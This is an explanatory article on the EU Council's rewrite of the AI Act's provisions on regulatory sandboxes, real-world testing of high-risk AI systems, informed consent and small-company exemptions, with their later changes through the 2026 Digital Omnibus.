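# The Council of the European Union and the AI Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing

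## How the Council came to rewrite the AI Act's innovation chapter

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it consists of prohibitions and duties, but one chapter, Articles 57 to 63, is meant to help companies develop AI within the law. The European Commission wrote the first version of that chapter in 2021, and the Council of the European Union rewrote it in 2022. The Council kept the Commission's main measure, the AI regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises and guides a company that develops or tests an AI system before it reaches the market. It added a right to test high-risk systems on real people outside any sandbox and an exemption for very small companies from one of the Act's costlier duties.

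### The Council and the Act

The Council brings together ministers from the member states' governments. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the Council and the European Parliament must both accept the same final text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the state in the chair, known as the presidency, drafts the compromise texts. For the AI Act, the presidency presented these drafts to officials from all the governments in a working party on telecommunications. The member states' ambassadors to the EU then reviewed the result before it went to ministers.

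A general approach is the Council's agreed negotiating position on a proposed law. The presidency uses it as a mandate in trilogues, the meetings where Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a common text. The Council noted in its press release of 6 December 2022, *Council of EU* (2022), that trilogues on the AI Act could begin only once Parliament had adopted its own position.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or border control, or because it belongs to a product that EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I). Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider (the company that develops it) must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of in-house procedures for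 keeping the product compliant. It must then show that the system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most Annex III uses. The provider also signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, for Annex III uses, normally registers the system in an EU database. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

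Because these duties apply before a system is sold, they make testing difficult. A company may need to see how a recruitment tool behaves with actual applicants before it can show that the tool meets the requirements, but it cannot put the tool into service until it has shown this. An innovation chapter can ease the problem by letting an authority guide the company through the process, or by permitting trials that do not count as putting the system into service. The Commission proposed guidance by an authority, and the Council wanted to permit such trials as well.

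### What the Commission proposed

Title V of the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, "Measures in support of innovation", had three articles. Article 53 set out how national authorities or the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, could run sandboxes. Participants would follow a specific plan for a limited time under direct supervision. They would remain liable for harm to third parties, and any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would require immediate mitigation or, failing that, suspension. Article 54 allowed participants to reuse personal data, under conditions, to develop certain systems in the public interest. Article 55 required member states to help small providers and start-ups through priority access to sandboxes, training and advice, and lower fees for conformity assessment. Title V had no rule on testing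 in real-world conditions, inside or outside a sandbox, and exempted no one from the Act's duties because of their size.

### An idea older than the Act

On 16 November 2020, five months before that proposal, the Council adopted its *Council Conclusions on Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses* (2020), a political statement without legal force that set out what the governments hoped to see in laws of this kind. The conclusions described sandboxes as frameworks for testing new technologies, products or services for a limited time and in a limited part of a sector, under supervision and with safeguards, and "where appropriate in a real-world environment". They noted that regulators already used sandboxes in finance, health, aviation, transport and energy.

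The Council paired sandboxes with experimentation clauses, legal provisions that give the authorities who enforce a law some flexibility, case by case, with tests of new technology. These clauses are often the legal basis for sandboxes. The Council expected that companies, especially small ones, would find it easier to innovate and grow. It also expected what it called regulatory learning, in which regulators use early evidence of how a new technology is used to learn how to regulate it better. Experiments still had to respect the precautionary principle and existing levels of protection.

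The Council ended the conclusions with requests to the Commission, including one for an overview of the experimentation clauses already in EU law. It also committed to assess whether to include such clauses when it discussed legislative proposals. The document contains all the elements of the later rewrite in general form, though AI appears only as one example of a new technology.

### The drafts

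The Council began work under Portugal's presidency in the spring of 2021, with meetings and workshops. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of that year, presented the first compromise text on 30 November. It covered only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, which deal with definitions, prohibited practices and the classification of high-risk systems, so it left Title V unchanged.

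France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and redrafted the remaining articles in instalments. It could draw on written comments and drafting suggestions on Articles 30 to 85, which most delegations had sent by the end of January, according to its progress report of 16 May 2022 (available in Swedish as the Council of the EU's *Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens*, 2022).

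Articles 54a, 54b and 55a first appear in the instalment on innovation, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), whose revised version is dated 7 March 2022. The French presidency marked each article as new compared with the Commission's proposal, and no earlier compromise text had covered Title V. Slovenia's stopped at Article 7, and France's previous instalments covered Articles 8 to 29 and 40 to 52. Article 54a allowed providers to test Annex III systems in real-world conditions, Article 54b required the informed consent of the people involved, and Article 55a exempted microenterprises from having to set up a quality management system. To support these articles, France added four definitions, an article on supervision by market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce the Act) and an annex on what a provider must register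 about a test. One of the definitions addressed the problem of timing by specifying that a test that met all the conditions of Article 54a would not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

The working party discussed the draft on 10 March, and two weeks later the presidency asked for written comments. The Council circulated Estonia's reply on 20 April as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2022). Estonia favoured experimentation but found the new sandbox article "too prescriptive". It wanted a general description in the law and the details in a guidance document, so that the rules would not lock authorities into one model. It said that matters such as the maximum length of participation, or the contents of the plan that a company agrees with the authority, could be left to whoever ran the sandbox.

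Estonia's second complaint was about structure. It asked for an experimentation clause in Article 53 as the basis for both sandboxes and real-world testing, and proposed folding Article 54a into that article. It cited the conclusions of November 2020 in support. The French draft already let authorities supervise real-world tests at the request of sandbox participants, so the disagreement was less about allowing such tests in a sandbox than about having separate rules for tests outside one. Estonia also considered the conditions for testing too heavy. It argued that supervision inside a sandbox already limited the risk to fundamental rights, and that a long entry procedure might lead companies to avoid sandboxes and real-world tests altogether.

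These comments help to explain the next revision, though not the origin of Article 54a, since Estonia was reacting to it. On 17 June the French presidency presented the working party with a consolidated text of the whole Act, a second *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 15 June. It had thoroughly revised Articles 53 to 54b in response to contributions from the delegations. It made the sandbox article much shorter, saying that it wanted to give member states more flexibility, and added a paragraph that expressly allowed real-world testing within a sandbox. Articles 54a and 54b now covered only tests outside a sandbox. Estonia thus got the looser text it had asked for, but the presidency separated the two routes more sharply than before, which was the opposite of what Estonia wanted. The presidency also dropped a change it had made in March, a new legal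 basis for using personal data in sandboxes, because it feared that opponents could challenge it in court as incompatible with the EU's data protection law.

The Czech presidency inherited this design in July. It began with a policy debate on 5 July and used the outcome to write a second compromise text. The working party considered a third on 22 and 29 September, and a fourth on 25 October and 8 November. Most of the well-known disputes of these months concerned other parts of the Act, such as the definition of an AI system and the treatment of general-purpose AI. The ambassadors examined the final version on 18 November and agreed unanimously to send it to ministers unchanged. The ministers adopted it as the Council's general approach on 6 December 2022, also unanimously.

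### The reasons the Council gave

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the ambassadors' covering note to ministers dated 25 November, explains that the changes to the sandbox article were meant to create a "more innovation-friendly" legal framework and promote "evidence-based regulatory learning". It adds that the measures on small companies were also meant to lighten their administrative burden. The note describes the real-world tests under Articles 54a and 54b as "unsupervised", meaning that no authority guides the company as it would in a sandbox, but the company must still observe specific conditions and safeguards.

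In May the French presidency had justified the same changes by saying it wanted a more innovation-friendly and future-proof framework. By November, "regulatory learning" had replaced "future-proof". Both phrases appear in the 2020 conclusions, so the Council was using language it already had before it saw the Commission's proposal, and probably acting on a conviction it already held. In the note, the ambassadors gave ministers no example of a product that the Commission's version would have held back, and no estimate of how many companies would use the new routes.

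### From negotiating position to law

Six months passed before Parliament was ready to negotiate. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 17 October, recounts the talks up to that autumn. The later dates come from the EU's own records and from *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including testing requirement* by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation.

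- **14 June 2023:** Parliament confirmed its position in a plenary vote. The first trilogue followed the same day, and the institutions set out their priorities.
- **18 July 2023:** At the second trilogue the negotiators reached a compromise on most of the innovation chapter. Beforehand the Council of the EU (2023) had asked governments how far they could move, for instance on whether every member state must have a sandbox.
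- **2–3 October 2023:** The third trilogue, in Strasbourg, settled further uncontroversial parts of the Act. Talks on how to classify high-risk systems were inconclusive.
- **24 October 2023:** Articles 54a and 54b, still open, were on the agenda of the fourth trilogue. The presidency had proposed additional safeguards, which it thought necessary for a deal with Parliament.
- **9 December 2023:** Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on the whole Act.
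- **2024:** Parliament approved the text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. The EU published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- **13 March 2026:** The Council adopted its general approach on the Omnibus. By 17 April, the Council of the EU (2026) reported, negotiators had also provisionally agreed on an Article 60a, a further provision on real-world testing outside sandboxes.
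- **7 May 2026:** The two institutions reached a provisional agreement, according to Digital Policy Alert.
- **June 2026:** Parliament adopted the compromise on 16 June, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records, and the Council approved it on 29 June, the date of the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).
- **July 2026:** The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

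In the recitals to the Omnibus, Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national enforcement bodies had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the high-risk duties for that reason, and also extended several measures for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

The legislators renumbered the articles for the final Act and changed some terms. The professional user of a system in the Council's drafts became the "deployer", and the list of product-safety laws moved from Annex II to Annex I. The articles of the innovation chapter correspond as follows.

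| Subject | Council's text of 2022 | AI Act | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulatory sandboxes | Article 53 | Articles 57 and 58 | Commission, April 2021 |
| Reuse of personal data in a sandbox | Article 54 | Article 59 | Commission, April 2021 |
| Real-world testing outside a sandbox | Article 54a | Article 60 | French presidency, March 2022 |
| Informed consent to such testing | Article 54b | Article 61 | French presidency, March 2022 |
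| Support for small companies | Article 55 | Article 62 | Commission, April 2021 |
| Exemptions for particular companies | Article 55a | Article 63 | French presidency, March 2022 |

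## AI regulatory sandboxes: supervised development and testing

Article 53 of the general approach provided that national authorities "may" establish AI regulatory sandboxes to supervise, guide and support companies while they developed, trained, tested and validated innovative AI systems that were not yet on the market or in service. The Council of the EU left the decision to each country and set no minimum number of sandboxes and no deadline.

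### A company's path through the sandbox

Any provider, or company that intended to become one, could apply to join a sandbox, alone or with a future user of the system. The authority selected participants against eligibility criteria and agreed a specific plan with each. How long each could take part depended on the project's complexity and scale, and the authority could extend that period.

A company developing a recruitment tool might work through the Act's data requirements with the authority and then try the tool on actual applicants. The Council's text expressly allowed such real-world tests inside a sandbox, under the authority's supervision. The company and the authority first had to agree on the terms, particularly the safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights.

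When the company left the sandbox, the authority wrote an exit report on what the company had done, the results and the lessons. On request, it also issued written proof of the activities the company had completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments for some systems, could take both documents into account but did not have to.

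Exit reports would stay confidential unless the company and the authority both agreed to publish them. The authorities would instead publish annual reports with good practices, lessons and recommendations, but without sensitive operational data from police, border and asylum services. A board of member states' representatives would publish a summary. This reporting would put into practice the "regulatory learning" that the Council had wanted since 2020.

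The article left the details to implementing acts, which are secondary rules that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has voted on them. These would set common principles for selecting participants, running and ending a sandbox project, and the terms of participation, while leaving authorities as much flexibility as possible. Estonia had asked for the details to go into a guidance document. The Council took them out of the law itself but kept them binding on the authorities.

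### Protection from fines

A company that discovers in a sandbox that its system breaks the law will hesitate to show this to a regulator who can fine it. The Council therefore barred administrative fines for companies that respected the sandbox plan and the terms of their participation and followed the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extended beyond the AI Act to any EU or national law that applied to the supervised system, which would include data protection law. It covered only fines, so the authorities could still order a company to correct or stop what it was doing.

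This clause provided that "the authorities" would impose no fines, but it did not make clear whether this meant only those running the sandbox or also others, such as a data protection authority that had never seen the project. Article 57(12) of the final Act resolves the point. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the text, shows the article with the 2026 changes marked. On much the same conditions as before, a participant faces no fines for infringing the AI Act. A participant is protected from fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

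This narrowing left companies with less protection than it might seem to. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Much of the work in a sandbox is therefore outside the Act, and immunity from the Act's fines is useful mainly during real-world tests. Data protection law, by contrast, applies from the first training run on personal data. Article 57(10) softens the effect by requiring data protection authorities to be involved whenever a system processes such data, but a company is protected from fines under that law only if the authorities also advise it on compliance.

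Participants remained liable for damage in every version of the text. The Council's article covered any damage caused in the course of participation, while the Act refers to damage that the experiment inflicts on third parties. Neither article includes a reason for keeping liability, but it may be that compensation protects people who had no part in the agreement between the company and the authority. An authority has little cause to fine a company for following its guidance, but an exemption from liability would have left a person harmed by the experiment, such as a wrongly rejected job applicant, to bear the loss.

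### Two disputes with Parliament

The Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU set out two differences with Parliament over sandboxes in a note of 10 July 2023, before the second trilogue.

The first difference was over whether countries must have a sandbox. Parliament wanted at least one in every member state. The presidency asked governments whether they could accept this if countries could set one up jointly, or meet the obligation by joining an EU-level sandbox run by the Commission or the European Data Protection Supervisor. Article 57(1) of the Act similarly requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox, but lets it share one with other countries or take part in an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. The Council gave up the voluntary approach and in return secured a cheaper way for small countries to comply.

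The second difference concerned what a company would gain from taking part in a sandbox. To encourage participation, Parliament wanted a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would assume a system met certain requirements unless there was evidence that it did not. The presidency was willing to explore this if the company had to include the exit report in its declaration of conformity. It also raised the possibility of bringing notified bodies into the sandbox so that they could assess a system while the company was still developing it.

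The Act contains no presumption. Under Article 57(7), companies may use the exit report and the written proof to demonstrate compliance, and market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take them "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This goes further than the Council's original text, which only allowed them to take the documents into account, but falls far short of what Parliament wanted. An assessor can give weight to a favourable exit report and still conclude that the system fails. The presidency's condition disappeared along with the presumption, since companies can choose whether to use the report. The idea about notified bodies survives only as a general requirement in Article 58 that sandboxes make it easier for them to be involved.

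The presidency had planned to settle only the main principles in July and leave the drafting to technical meetings. In September, Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement* still described a deal on sandboxes as near. The final articles also differ from the Council's versions in several smaller ways.

| Subject | Council's Article 53 | Articles 57 and 58 of the Act |
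|---|---|---|
| Significant risks found during testing | No specific rule | Adequate mitigation is compulsory; if none is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation |
| Other regulators | The authority cooperates with them "where appropriate" | Data protection authorities must be involved if the system processes personal data |
| Decision on an application | No time limit | Three months, under rules the Commission must adopt |
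| Annual reports | Authorities publish them | Authorities send them to the Commission's AI Office and the board, and publish them or extracts |
| Effect in other countries | Sandboxes should make cross-border cooperation easier | Participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU, under rules the Commission must adopt |

The first row restores something the Commission had proposed in 2021 and the Council had left out of its article.

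### Reusing personal data

Sandboxes also give some projects easier access to data. Article 54 of the general approach, now Article 59, lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The project must serve a substantial public interest in one of these areas: public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration. The Council's list also included cybersecurity, which the final Act omits.

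Participants may use personal data only if it is necessary for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems and anonymised or synthetic data would not suffice. They must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment, monitor for high risks to the people whose data they use, and delete the data when the project or the retention period ends. The competent authority publishes a short summary of the project on its website.

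The final article is stricter than the Council's in two respects. The Council would have let participants share data with outsiders if data protection law permitted it and all participants agreed, whereas the Act forbids sharing any personal data created in the sandbox. The Act also bans any processing that leads to decisions affecting the people whose data is used. The same conditions apply to police work, but a specific EU or national law must also allow the processing.

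### The state of the sandboxes in December 2026

The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox in operation. Few were close. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports figures for August 2025, which it credits to Parliament's research service: Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had declared an intention to do so and sixteen had communicated no plans. (The figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states.)

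In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council moved the deadline for countries to set up sandboxes to 2 August 2027. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), the EU had only one operational sandbox when they reached their provisional agreement in May 2026. That figure may date from August 2025 and so miss any sandbox that opened in between. Even so, most countries had no operational sandbox when the extension was agreed.

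Shaping Tomorrow reported in July 2026 that Spain's sandbox, run by its AI supervision agency AESIA, had hosted 12 high-risk systems. This shows that an authority can run such a scheme with real companies, but not that participants reach the market sooner. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the companies have not yet had to pass the conformity assessment that an exit report is supposed to speed up.

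The Omnibus also added Article 57(3a), which lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems that it supervises itself, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office must work closely with the relevant national authorities, and national sandboxes keep their own responsibilities. When the Commission first proposed the change, the law firm CMS wrote that the AI Office would operate this sandbox from 2028, but the final article sets no date and does not require the AI Office to run one. An EU-level sandbox is unlikely to relieve a government of its own duty to provide one, because it covers too narrow a group of systems to replace a national sandbox.

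The Commission is responsible for setting common rules for all these sandboxes. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (European Commission, 2025), and took comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The draft gives small companies priority and lets them take part for free, while authorities may recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The European Data Protection Supervisor submitted formal comments on 6 March 2026 (EDPS, 2026).

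The Commission had still not adopted the rules by 1 April, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted. The Omnibus then added a requirement for detailed rules on governance, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries and the EU, as shown by the comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The delay matters to companies because Article 58 mostly sets out what the Commission's rules must guarantee, so the three-month limit for decisions, free access for small companies and recognition in other countries all depend on those rules.

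### Will companies come, and what will they get?

Parliament recognised early that companies might have too little reason to join a sandbox, but negotiators dropped its remedy. The Act offers participants advice, protection from some fines and an exit report. The report is least useful to most providers of Annex III systems, though they might seem to need it most, because they assess their own conformity and have no outside assessor whose work it could speed up. It helps them mainly later, if a market surveillance authority checks the system. Companies whose products must go through a notified body have more to gain. Both groups benefit from advice from the authority that may later inspect their systems, especially small firms without specialist lawyers, but it is hard to predict how many companies will think it justifies the paperwork.

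Capacity is a more immediate problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that some authorities might receive more resources than others. Article 57(4) requires governments to provide sufficient resources, and Article 58 adds that sandboxes must keep up with demand, but neither specifies staff numbers or a budget. The Commission may help with technical support, advice and tools. Sharing a sandbox is probably the most useful option for a small country, although a company there would then depend partly on an authority abroad. Under the Council's voluntary model, a government without the necessary staff could have waited. The compulsory model puts pressure on it to act, but also makes it more likely that some sandboxes will be formally established and do little.

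The research service is also concerned that uneven capacity might lead companies to choose the least strict sandbox. Mutual recognition could make this worse, since participation in a lenient sandbox is to have the same legal effects everywhere as participation in a demanding one. The Act provides for common principles to address this, but under the same article the Commission must leave authorities as much flexibility as possible, as the Council had proposed in its own text. How much sandboxes diverge will depend largely on how the Commission balances the two. The lack of a presumption of conformity limits the harm, because a lenient exit report does not bind a stricter authority elsewhere.

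EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) criticises experimentation itself, arguing that designing the Act for constant experiment and regulatory learning makes its rules less stable. Article 57(16) provides some support for this, since authorities' annual reports are to include recommendations on a possible revision of the Act, whereas the Council's version mentioned only the Act's application. So far, however, sandboxes have had little chance to make the rules less stable, and Parliament and the Council gave other reasons for the 2026 postponements.

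It remains unclear whether an AI sandbox involves any testing or only consultation with a regulator. Article 57 says that sandboxes "may" include real-world testing, so a country could meet its obligation with a scheme in which officials mostly review documents and answer questions. The article does call for a controlled environment that makes testing easier, and the Commission's rules must ensure that sandboxes help to develop tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But participants get no general exemption from the Act's requirements. Authorities may use their discretion in participants' favour only within the limits of existing law, and the special rule on personal data covers only certain public-interest projects. Estonia's experimentation clause might have gone further, depending on its wording.

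Sandboxes in other fields can offer more. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation with common principles for them. The proposal was for a common framework in areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to a Commission text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) described it as outwardly modest and non-binding but in fact a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, according to a Dutch government file in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

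The Council announced on 4 December that member states have since agreed on the recommendation. Such sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation also calls for clear liability conditions and for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. It does not amend the AI Act, so a company that wants to test an AI product under relaxed national rules may have to deal with two sandboxes at once. Article 57(4) of the Act leaves other sandboxes unaffected and requires member states to ensure that the authorities in charge of them cooperate.

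## Testing high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox

A company can enter a sandbox only if an authority runs one and admits the company. Article 54a of the Council's general approach let companies test high-risk systems on real people without a sandbox. The idea came from the Council. The Commission's and Parliament's columns for this article are empty in the table that negotiators used in October 2023 to compare their positions.

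The Act now defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that tests outside a sandbox designs and runs the test without an authority's guidance. It doesn't get an exit report or the sandbox's protection from fines.

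The law, like the French draft, treats a test differently from ordinary market use only if the company meets every condition. A label such as "beta" does not determine whether the Act applies, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, because the Act can also cover systems that a company supplies for free or uses itself.

### The Council's conditions

Article 54a covered only Annex III systems, so it left out AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider, alone or with a prospective user such as an employer, could test a system at any time before it went on the market.

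The Council of the EU required a company to write a real-world testing plan and send it to the market surveillance authority in each country where the test would take place. If the authority did not object within 30 days, the test could begin. The company also had to register the test in an EU database, but only the authorities and the Commission could see the entry unless the company agreed to make it public. Tests of critical infrastructure systems, and of systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, did not have to be registered.

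Other conditions applied during the test:

- The company had to be established in the EU or have a legal representative there.
- The test could last no longer than necessary, and at most 12 months.
- Both the company and the user had to oversee the test through qualified people with the training and authority to do so.
- They had to be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
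- People who were vulnerable because of age or disability needed appropriate protection.
- After a serious incident, the company had to inform the authority and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

The company remained liable for any damage. If a user took part, the two had to sign an agreement setting out their responsibilities.

Article 54b dealt with informed consent. Before the test, the company had to tell participants about its purpose, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience. It also had to explain how they could ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants had to be told that they could refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and they received a dated copy of their consent. If someone withdrew, the company could still use the data it had already collected. The only exception was for law enforcement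 tests that would be impossible if consent had to be sought. Then neither the test nor its outcome could have a negative effect on the person.

The ambassadors called such testing "unsupervised", which was accurate for its day-to-day running. But the authority could block a test before it began, and Article 63a let it suspend, end or change a test that broke the rules. The company also had to report the final outcomes. The weakness was that the authority would depend largely on the company, or on someone's complaint, to learn that something had gone wrong.

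### What agreement with Parliament cost

The table compares the Council's original text, the safeguards its Spanish presidency proposed on 17 October 2023 to win Parliament's agreement, and the final rules set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*.

| Subject | Council, December 2022 | Presidency, October 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authority can object within 30 days | Authority must approve; 45 days of silence count as approval | Authority must approve; 30 days of silence count as approval if national law provides for tacit approval |
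| Maximum length | 12 months | Six months, plus six more if the company notifies the authority and explains why | Same as October 2023 |
| Data of people who withdraw | Company can keep using it | People can demand immediate and permanent deletion | Same as October 2023 |
| Inspections | No specific power | Authorities can inspect unannounced, remotely or on site | Same as October 2023 |
| Police and border tests | No registration | Registration in a non-public part of the database | Same as October 2023 |
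| Police tests without consent | No negative effect on the person | The plan must also contain a detailed analysis of why there will be none | No analysis required; personal data must be deleted after the test |
| System's outputs | Reversible or possible to disregard | Reversible and possible to disregard | Same as October 2023 |

Prior approval, seemingly the Council's largest concession, changes little in countries whose law recognises tacit approval. Under both the 2022 text and the Act, a test there can go ahead if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The difference is greater in countries without tacit approval, because a company must wait for a decision and Article 60 sets no deadline for one.

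The Council moved further from its original position on inspections and data deletion. Authorities can now inspect tests instead of relying on what a company reports, and a company can lose part of its test data if participants withdraw. Article 61 largely repeats the Council's list of what participants must be told before they consent. The presidency had wanted the list to include the right to have their data deleted, but the final version leaves it out. Article 60 gives participants that right, but Article 61 does not require companies to tell them about it.

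### Example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a firm wants to test a CV-screening tool with an employer that recruits throughout the year, and sends its plan to the authority on 1 February 2027.

If the Council's 2022 text had become law, the authority could have objected until 3 March. If it had stayed silent, the test could have started on 4 March and run until 3 March 2028 without further notice.

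Under Article 60, the test can also start on 4 March if the authority has not replied and national law recognises tacit approval. (The presidency's 45 days would have moved the start to 19 March.) The first six months end on 3 September 2027. To continue until 3 March 2028, the firm must notify the authority beforehand and explain why it needs more time, but it does not need a second approval.

An applicant who agrees to take part can later withdraw and, under Article 60, demand that the firm delete her personal data, though her withdrawal does not undo what the firm has already done with it. The 2022 text would have let the firm keep using the data it had collected before she withdrew. An applicant who refuses from the start must not suffer for it, so the employer needs another way to assess that application, such as having a recruiter read it.

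The requirement that outputs be reversible also affects how the firm designs the test. If the employer rejects someone because of a low ranking and then fills the job, it may be impossible to reverse the decision. To avoid this, recruiters can assess every applicant without seeing the rankings, and the firm can compare the results afterwards. This shows how often the tool and the recruiters disagree, but not how recruiters behave when they can see the rankings. To find that out, the employer must show them the rankings and have a way to reconsider rejected applicants before it fills the job.

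The second six months run past 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin to apply. The test can continue after that date without a conformity assessment because it does not count as putting the tool into service. But the firm must complete the assessment before launching the tool after the test.

### Police tests without the subjects' knowledge

The police exception is harder to apply. If a police force tests a tool that identifies possible members of a fraud ring, asking the suspects for consent would warn them. The force can instead rely on the exception, but it must ensure that the test has no negative effect on them.

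A police force can nearly guarantee that a test has no negative effect on its subjects if investigators do not see the tool's results until they have closed the case. The results then cannot influence whom they question or search. The force would still be processing people's data without their knowledge, and the Act does not specify whether that alone is a negative effect.

If investigators see the results during the case, no one can give such a guarantee. The tool may point to an innocent person, who then faces surveillance or a search that the police cannot undo by disregarding the result later. Even a correct result can lead to an arrest, which is a negative effect for the person arrested. Read literally, the exception therefore rules out any test in which the police use the results against the people tested. Police tools usually affect people through what officers do next, so the condition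 would mean little if a police force could attribute the harm to the investigation rather than the test.

The written analysis that the presidency proposed would have made this question explicit before the test began. The final Act instead requires the data to be deleted. That limits the intrusion into privacy, but it may also destroy the records that a wrongly suspected person would need to show what happened. An authority can still refuse a plan that does not explain how the police will prevent negative effects. However, the rule on tacit approval also applies to police tests, so such a plan could go ahead because nobody had examined it in time. People who do not know about a test cannot withdraw from it or complain.

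The exception to the consent requirement covers only law enforcement, whereas the special rules on registration also cover migration, asylum and border control. An authority that tests a tool on asylum applicants must therefore ask for their consent unless the test is part of law enforcement.

### Evidence, silence and consent

The main argument for Article 60 is that some evidence can be gathered only outside the laboratory. A firm can measure a CV-screening tool's accuracy on old applications, but these do not show whether recruiters will trust it too much or whether new applicants will write their CVs differently. A limited test can reveal such problems before hundreds of employers have bought the tool.

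Testing under Article 60 can also be faster than using a sandbox. A company may be able to start after 30 days, while the planned rules allow up to three months just for a decision on a sandbox application. A company can use Article 60 even in a country that has no sandbox.

Regulators are less certain to benefit from real-world testing. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) counts it among the Act's instruments for regulatory learning and innovation support. An authority receives the testing plan and the final outcomes, but it writes no exit report. The duty to publish annual reports covers only sandboxes, so other authorities may not learn what a test showed.

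The most obvious objection is to tacit approval. If an authority is short of staff, a risky test could begin without anyone having read the plan. But the deadline prevents an authority from blocking tests through inaction, and the company must meet all the other conditions even if nobody checks its plan. The authority can also inspect or stop the test later. These safeguards may be enough for a tool whose mistakes are easy to correct, but they are less convincing when the first mistake could lead to someone losing a job. Governments can require an explicit decision under national law.

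Job applicants may fear that refusing to take part in a test will count against them, and employees may worry even more about refusing a manager. The Act requires that consent be freely given and that withdrawal carry no disadvantage, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to prove that refusal was the reason. A firm testing a system could reduce the pressure by collecting consent itself and not telling the employer who refused, though this works only if recruiters assess everyone in the same way. Requiring consent can also weaken the evidence, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

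The public can see very little about these tests. Annex IX of the Act lists what a company must register: an identification number, contact details for the provider and deployers, a short description of the system, a summary of the test plan, and any suspension or termination of the test. Article 71(4) keeps the Council's rule that the public can see this information only if the company agrees. Participants receive the identification number and can quote it to the authority, but they may have no public entry to look up. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding unreleased products from competitors. That interest is much weaker once a product is on sale, and the Act could have required publication then.

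### Products and vehicles: the 2026 changes

The Digital Omnibus extended real-world testing beyond the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The Commission had argued that wider use of sandboxes and real-world testing would benefit major European industries such as carmaking, according to a document published by the Council of the EU.

Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. Any testing rules in those laws still apply, so a manufacturer may have to satisfy two sets of rules for one trial.

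For products under Section B, such as vehicles, Parliament and the Council created a separate Article 60a. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so an industrial robot with high-risk AI now comes under this article too. Companies have no direct right to test under Article 60a. Each member state decides whether to allow testing, and those that do must adopt a framework, alone or with other countries, and notify the Commission before applying it. Authorities must then remove practical obstacles, for instance by giving companies access to public infrastructure.

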